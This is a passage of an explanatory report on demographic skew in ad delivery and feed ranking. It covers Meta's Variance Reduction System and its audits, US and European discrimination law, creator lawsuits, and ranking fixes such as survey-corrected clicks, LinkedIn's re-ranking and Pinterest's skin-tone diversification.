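Researchers have since found similar skews elsewhere. Corpus and Koenecke review an earlier study in which Facebook delivered advertisements for predatory colleges disproportionately to Black users, and a California food-benefit campaign that reached too few Spanish speakers. Their own audit of a state agency's Google campaign also found a skew towards men, but they could not isolate the cause because they had no paired advertisements.

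Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, again used paired advertisements to study ad delivery at Meta, Facebook's owner. They mainly wanted to test a system that Meta had built to settle a discrimination case. Under normal delivery, an advertisement for a hair product associated with Black women went to an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black.

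### From a housing charge to a new delivery system

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published their first results within a week of the charge. Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, so HUD referred it to the Justice Department, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*.

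Facebook had already agreed, in a separate 2019 settlement, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can still affect which groups see an advertisement, even when advertisers can't use those targeting options.

According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 under the June 2022 settlement, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It also stopped using a tool that found new audiences for housing advertisements and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reports that Meta launched the system for American housing advertisements in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit advertisements that October, an extension the settlement did not require.

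The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of people who meet the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta's services. The actual audience consists of those who have seen this one. For gender, the gap between them is:

variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's delivered share| + |women's eligible share − women's delivered share|)

The shares are measured in impressions. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but men get 40 percent of the delivered ones, the variance is 10 percent. To close the gap, Meta would have to move 100 of every 1,000 impressions from women to men. The calculation for race uses four groups, and Meta estimates people's race from their surnames and ZIP codes.

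When the gap is too large, the system changes Meta's bids in the auction that decides which advertisement a person sees. Each advertisement's value in that auction is:

total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of 10, a quality score of 0.05, and a predicted response rate of 2 percent for one viewer and 1 percent for another. Multiplying the bid by the response rate and adding the quality score gives values of 0.25 and 0.15, so the advertisement beats a rival worth 0.20 only for the first viewer. Raising the bid for the second viewer to 16 gives a value of 0.21, and the advertisement wins for that viewer too. The system uses an embedding of the viewer and the latest overall measurements to predict whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gaps. It does not receive the individual viewer's race or gender, so the embedding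 serves as a proxy for them. Such proxies may also have helped to cause the skew.

### What the system achieved

Meta's engineers reported significant improvement for housing advertisements (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*). For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required a variance of no more than 10 percent by gender in 91.7 percent of them and by estimated race in 81 percent. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, verified that Meta had met these targets, but it worked from figures Meta supplied and could not inspect the company's internal data.

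Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently with 36 pairs of advertisements. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. None was really for housing. Racial variance exceeded 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without the system and fell below 10 percent in all 18 with it.

This check is partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the results of the advertisements that had used the system. Those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test does show that the system made audiences for different advertisements more alike, but it does not show that Meta had chosen the right target.

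The label also made a difference. For the hair product, these were the results:

| How the researchers labelled the advertisement | Black users' share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No special label | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The system appears to have done much less where no court required it, although the comparison covered only one product and three audiences. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that the system applies to advertisements that advertisers label as housing, employment or credit. Meta also checks for advertisements that lack the label.

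Across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. The system could therefore satisfy a settlement meant to widen access to opportunities by showing them to fewer people.

The targets had other gaps. Because they counted impressions, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also gave small and large campaigns equal weight. Imana and colleagues calculated from data on political advertisements that the largest 19 percent of campaigns accounted for 79 percent of impressions. Meta could in theory have left those campaigns out and still met the target for race, though the researchers do not say that it did.

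The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have said publicly what happened to the system after that date. Corpus and Koenecke, who presented their paper that week, describe it as still in use. If oversight ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to the reviewer, but the Fair Housing Act still applies to it.

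### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer tells a platform not to show a vacancy to women. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, a platform may have a neutral rule of showing vacancies to the people most likely to click. If that rule leads it to show a mechanic's job to 30 percent of qualified men and 10 percent of equally qualified women, European law allows the rule only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

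Two European equality bodies have applied this reasoning to Facebook. Both cases relied on test advertisements by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found that Facebook showed some vacancies mostly to women and others, such as mechanics' jobs, mostly to men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect discrimination and recommended that Meta change its system. Neither decision is legally binding, so any practical effect depends on Meta's response or a later court case.

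American law calls the two forms disparate treatment and disparate impact. In an employment case about disparate impact, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the complainant can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Congress wrote this test into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

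In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about job discrimination, then moved to close cases that relied on disparate impact alone. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue. But the government is now unlikely to bring another disparate impact case like the one against Meta, and private claimants have far less power than the government to obtain a platform's internal data before suing.

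It is also unsettled how far employment law applies to a platform that only carries an employer's advertisement. Platforms can invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish. Ali and colleagues argue that their results weaken this defence, because Facebook's own delivery choices created a skew the advertiser had not requested.

### The creators who sued YouTube

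People whose ordinary posts lose exposure have had much less success in court. A group of LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in 2019, and a group of Black and Hispanic creators did the same in 2020. Both groups alleged that YouTube's software restricted their videos or reduced their reach because of who they were. Federal courts in California had dismissed both cases by the end of 2023.

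The LGBTQ creators' free speech claims failed because the First Amendment restrains only the government, and an appeals court had already held that YouTube is a private company even though it hosts public debate. Section 230 was an obstacle to several of their other claims, since it protects publishing decisions such as which videos to show or restrict.

The Black and Hispanic creators also relied on an 1866 civil rights law that forbids racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts. Under that law, they had to show that the discrimination was intentional, so a racial gap in views would not be enough. The judge accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race but found that the creators' comparisons between their videos and other people's did not plausibly show that this one had, because the videos differed in too many other ways.

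An advertiser can avoid that problem by running two advertisements that differ in one respect, but a creator cannot easily publish the same video as both a Black person and a white person with the same ten years of followers. The dismissals therefore show how hard it is for outsiders to get far enough in court to demand the company's records, and do not establish that YouTube treated the creators fairly.

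### Which laws cover unpaid recommendations

The American rules on housing and job advertisements do not cover most of what appears in a feed. If a comedian's clips reach fewer people because of the comedian's race, those laws do not count this as losing a home or a job offer, even if the comedian makes a living from the clips. The 1866 contract law could apply to intentional racial discrimination, but it does not cover gender or sexual orientation.

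European equality law has gaps as well. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. Its 2000 directive on race does not, but it is unclear whether ranking a post lower counts as denying its author a service. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including those from unpaid recommendations, but this does not give an individual creator a ruling on a particular post.

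The Act's rules on advertising are narrower. Besides banning targeting by sensitive traits, the Act forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. But it counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this definition by collecting 7,095 videos over ten days from three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with a supposed minor and an adult with the same interests.

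Formal advertisements shown to the minors showed no sign of profiling. Promotional videos that TikTok was not paid to show followed the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal advertisements followed the adults' interests. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the study did not compare races or genders. The definition that excludes these videos from formal advertising would also exclude a manager's unpaid post about a job vacancy, even if the feed showed it almost entirely to men.

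## What reduces bias in feeds and what it costs

Meta's Variance Reduction System made ad audiences more balanced before anyone had established why they were unbalanced. This was possible because a legal settlement set the target. Ordinary posts have no such target, so a platform has to decide which cause of bias to address, and fixing one cause may not affect another.

| Source of the skew | Repair | What the repair leaves in place |
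|---|---|---|
| Users' quick reactions | Adjust clicks using surveys of what people want | Prejudice that people hold on reflection |
| Designers' rules and weights | Change the rule or weight | Prejudice in the behaviour the feed still counts |
| Stereotypes in training data | Relabel the data and retrain the model | Skew from clicks and popularity |
| Group sizes and early popularity | Show new creators to more people, or reorder the list | Viewers' own bias when they choose |

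Changing a weight or a label can be simple. Facebook could stop counting angry reactions by changing one number, and annotators can relabel tweets once they know the dialect. The other repairs are harder to explain because they address skew that nobody can trace to one faulty rule.

### Correcting clicks with surveys

Agan and colleagues propose a correction for bias in quick reactions. The platform asks a small sample of users how much they want to see certain posts, and records whether they click on them. It trains a model to predict the difference between the two from everything else it knows about the user and the post. It then adds that prediction to the ranking of every post:

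corrected score = predicted clicks + predicted (preference − clicks)

The hurried users clicked on 18.2 percent of own-group posts and 15.4 percent of out-group posts but valued both equally. If both kinds of post score 18.2 in the survey on the same scale, the model adds nothing to the own-group posts and 2.8 points to the others, which makes their scores equal. The correction has to be accurate, because own-group posts would still rank higher if they kept a lead of even 0.1 points.

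A platform doesn't need to know anyone's race or religion to reduce bias in its feed. A feed can disadvantage a group only if its data contain proxies for that group, and the model can use the same proxies to learn how clicks differ from preferences.

A platform without survey ratings could compare a quick behaviour with a slower one. If the penalty against out-group authors is 0.2 for viewing and 0.1 for commenting, the comparison shows only the difference of 0.1, so the platform also needs to estimate how much bias remains in the comments. Agan and colleagues suggest asking people how automatically they do each behaviour. They report no test of either correction.

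Both corrections assume that people are less prejudiced when they stop to think. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that this may not hold for politics. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, then made a third list of the ten each user wanted most.

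Twitter's ranking showed angrier tweets than the newest-first list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political sides, by 0.24. Users wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the newest-first list. A list based on users' stated preferences was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost all the fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and posts by the other side became rarer.

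This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion on Facebook. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If some users' prejudice against an ethnic group is equally deliberate, a survey-based correction will preserve it. The comparison was exploratory, however, and drew on a pool of only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by favouring the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more of their own side.

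### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

In May 2026 *Nature* published an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built and ran their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third ranked posts lower if they were likely to be toxic or came from people who post extremely often, and higher if they were likely to encourage constructive dialogue.

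The engagement feed showed roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. The redesigned feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ elsewhere.

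Brady's team and Milli's team measured divisive or toxic content. Neither measured prejudice against a race, religion or gender, and neither tracked which groups' posts lost exposure. Demoting toxic posts could widen a racial gap in exposure if the classifier rates posts in African American English as more toxic than they are.

A platform with an LLM ranker can take the easier step of rewording the ranker's instructions. In the April 2026 audit by Pagan and colleagues, asking for popular posts instead of informative or controversial ones cut the average difference between the chosen posts and the pool to about a quarter. The wording changed the style of the chosen posts much more than their authors' political leanings. In the team's later study, though, men's advantage depended heavily on the goal given in the instructions, so a platform would have to test each wording for the groups it is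 concerned about.

### Re-ranking a list of ten

Re-ranking can narrow a gap in exposure whatever made the scores differ. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a procedure that LinkedIn used. The platform first sets a target share for each group. At every place in the list, counting from the top, each group then has a minimum and a maximum number of posts:

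minimum = place × target share, rounded down

maximum = place × target share, rounded up

If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the procedure takes that group's best remaining post. Otherwise it takes the best remaining post from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose group A wrote 60 percent of the candidate posts and group B wrote 40 percent, and the platform uses these shares as its targets. A's best posts score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. B's best score 0.81, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75. By score alone, B would get only the eighth and tenth places. The procedure gives this order instead:

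| Place | Minimum from B | B's posts so far | Post placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | A, 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | B, 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | A, 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | B, 0.79 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | A, 0.88 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | A, 0.86 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | B, 0.77 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | A, 0.84 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | B, 0.75 |

B now has four of the ten places. If attention falls with rank by the usual logarithmic formula, B's share of exposure rises from 13 to 33 percent, and the list's value to viewers falls by 1.2 percent. B still gets less than 40 percent of the exposure because rounding down allows each of its posts to be put in the lowest place permitted.

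Geyik and colleagues prove that this procedure always meets the minimums for two or three groups. It can fail with four or more, and combining two genders with two age bands already makes four.

### Results at LinkedIn and Pinterest

LinkedIn tested the procedure in 2018 on the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates, not on its feed. For three weeks, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters got re-ranked results. The target for each search was the gender balance among all the candidates who matched the search.

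| | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Shortfall of the less represented gender in the first 100 places, roughly | 23% | 1% |

The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn introduced re-ranking for all recruiters. "Representative" here means only that the results reflect the gender mix of the candidates who matched the search. If a search matched 80 men and 20 women, the procedure aimed for 20 percent women, regardless of why so few women had matched.

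It is uncertain whether LinkedIn still does this. In 2023, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues mentioned re-ranking as something a product team could add. In a 2025 audit of the same tool, Behzad and colleagues found minority groups under-represented near the top of many searches, and gender disparities within the first 100 places. Even the 2018 procedure would leave some shortfall near the top, since a group that makes up 10 percent of candidates has no guaranteed place before the tenth. The auditors also had to infer candidates' gender and race, so their results do not prove that LinkedIn dropped the procedure.

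Pinterest used re-ranking to change who appears in pictures. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, describe how software sorted fashion and beauty pictures into four ranges of skin tone. At first the system took the best remaining picture from each range in turn. Later it used a method called a determinantal point process, which weighs a picture's predicted usefulness against its similarity to those already chosen:

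value of the next picture = 2θ × usefulness + variety term

The platform sets θ. Suppose one candidate picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the picture before it and another has 0.2, which gives them variety terms of −1.02 and −0.04. With θ at 1, the more similar picture must score 0.49 higher on usefulness to be shown next, but with θ at 10 it must score only 0.05 higher.

Pinterest measured variety as the share of requests whose top results included all four ranges:

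| Where Pinterest took turns between ranges | Change in variety | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +250% | Rose |
| Related products | +270% | No clear change |
| Home feed for new users | +650% | No clear change |

These percentages are probably so large because the starting shares were low. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so at most 13 percent of new users' requests can have shown all four ranges before the change. Silva and colleagues do not give the actual shares.

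Re-ranking also cannot use pictures that candidate generation has left out. When Pinterest fetched a larger and more varied set of candidates for new users' home feeds, variety rose by a further 63 percent. Neither step helps if few people have uploaded such pictures.

Pinterest (2023) extended the approach to body type in women's fashion and wedding content, and a later company page still lists its skin tone and body type tools. But He, He and colleagues, Pinterest engineers writing in 2026, report that a new method replaced the determinantal point process in the last stage of the home feed in early 2025. They describe variety in topic, text and visual style but do not mention skin tone, so skin tone may no longer affect the order of that feed.

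### Giving new creators a chance

Re-ranking uses the scores a system already has, but a new creator may have a low score only because few people have seen their posts. Exploration means deliberately showing such posts to find out how people respond. Showing the two cooks to equal numbers of new people kept their audiences much closer in size than favoring the more popular one did.

Exploration alone does not guarantee fair outcomes. In *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers*, Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák (2023) analysed a model in which creators differ in quality. Outcomes were usually unfair without exploration, and even with it, only the best and worst creators were certain of a fair outcome.

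To remedy this, *The Order of Recommendation Matters* proposes showing each user two creators, one after the other, and dividing users equally among all possible pairs in both orders. In the model, users follow the first creator they see, and follow the second only if that creator is better. With three creators and six users, the best creator ends up with four followers, the middle one with three and the worst with two. A weak creator gains followers by appearing first. If the worst creator always came first and the best always came before the middle one, the worst would have twice as many followers as the middle one.

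In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80 percent of runs, compared with only 57 percent for some creators when the platform recommended by popularity alone. Users found good creators just as quickly. The advantage disappeared when the simulation started with about 5 percent of the viewing history from a real collection of film ratings. With more history, recommending by popularity was fairer, so a platform would have to act early.

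The method also needs many users if they don't consistently follow the better creator. By the paper's formula, a platform with 100 creators would need about 218,000 users if they follow the better creator 90 percent of the time, and nearly 15 million if they do so 60 percent of the time.

"Fair" here means that creators' follower counts match their quality. The model assumes that all users agree about quality, and it doesn't include prejudice. If real viewers marked a creator down for a foreign name, the paired comparisons would record that as lower quality. Exploration can correct for bad luck and a late start, but correcting for viewers' bias would require a different method.

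Simulations of fairness rules give conflicting long-term results. Behzad and colleagues describe one in which rules for equal exposure in contact suggestions looked fair overall but left minority groups further behind over time. They also describe a labour market model in which short-term fairness rules led to lasting equality.

### Data on race and gender

A platform that wants to balance exposure between groups usually needs to know who belongs to them, and many people would rather not say. Deleting demographic data would still leave other data that correlates with it. LinkedIn invites members to state their demographic traits. Under its framework, staff first look for the cause of a gap between groups, then try repairs such as better training data. They use demographic data only if those repairs fail and the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

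Some ways of reducing bias, such as the survey correction and exploration, do not need group labels. Pinterest labels the skin tone visible in a picture but does not try to predict the user's ethnicity. It can use these labels to vary who appears in pictures, but not to check whether Black creators get their share of exposure.

Software that guesses traits makes mistakes, and re-ranking can magnify them. Suppose 100 candidates include 40 women and 60 men, and the software mislabels one in ten of each. It labels 42 people as women, of whom 36 are women and six are men. Suppose also that the scores are so biased that every man outscores every woman. A procedure that reserves four of the first ten places for people labelled as women will give all four to mislabelled men, because they have the highest scores of anyone with that label. The platform would count this list as representative, although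 it contains no women. Real scores are seldom that biased, but a milder bias has the same effect to a lesser degree. Behzad and colleagues cite a method by Mehrotra and Celis that takes labelling errors into account and improves the results.

### Lost relevance and displaced authors

The measured loss of relevance has been small. LinkedIn found no significant change in its main business figures, and engagement at Pinterest held steady or rose. Silva and colleagues suggest that their systems had room to offer more variety without becoming less useful. But these results come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publish fixes that failed.

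The method used to diversify a feed affects engagement. When Pinterest replaced strict turn-taking in its product recommendations with a method that weighed variety against usefulness, variety fell slightly, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5 percent.

Short tests can overstate how much engagement a feed loses by showing more varied content. When Pinterest removed the rules that keep its home feed varied, people saved more pictures on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer. That test concerned topics and visual style, so it is only indirect evidence about skin tone or gender.

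An average can hide effects on individual authors. In the ten-place list, two posts by group A with scores of 0.82 and 0.80 lose their places to posts by group B with scores of 0.77 and 0.75. The authors who lost places may reasonably object that the platform treated them worse because of their group. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that raising women's share of search results above their share of qualified candidates is incompatible with equal treatment. They keep such measures out of the prediction model and leave them to product teams, who know more about the context.

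The objection is strongest if a score means the same thing for both groups. LinkedIn checks this by comparing people with equal scores and seeing whether they do equally well afterwards. If B's posts with a score of 0.77 are as valuable to viewers as A's with 0.82, B's scores are too low, and moving its posts up corrects an error. Clicks are a poor test of this because viewers' prejudice affects them too. Survey ratings would be better, at least where people do not defend the prejudice when asked. If the scores are accurate, moving B's posts up harms the displaced authors, and the platform needs a reason other than correcting an error.

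### Engineering taste

Ranking a feed by engagement is a company's decision, as is choosing whose faces or opinions users should see more of. Some people will say a platform has no business making that choice for them, but users do not always like engagement ranking either. Twitter's users wanted the political tweets in its ranked feed less than the newest ones, and Bluesky's users enjoyed the redesigned feed at least as much as the engagement feed.

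The charge is harder to answer when staff have to judge content, because whoever decides what counts as constructive dialogue may be biased. Varying skin tones in pictures of nail polish requires less judgement. Pinterest limited the practice to categories and parts of the app where its research suggested people wanted it, and it also lets users choose a skin tone range for beauty searches.

Platforms could let people turn off these bias corrections, as Twitter let them turn off its ranked feed. Viewers would then keep control of what they see. But the most prejudiced viewers would probably be among the first to turn the corrections off, and authors from the groups they dislike would lose those readers again.
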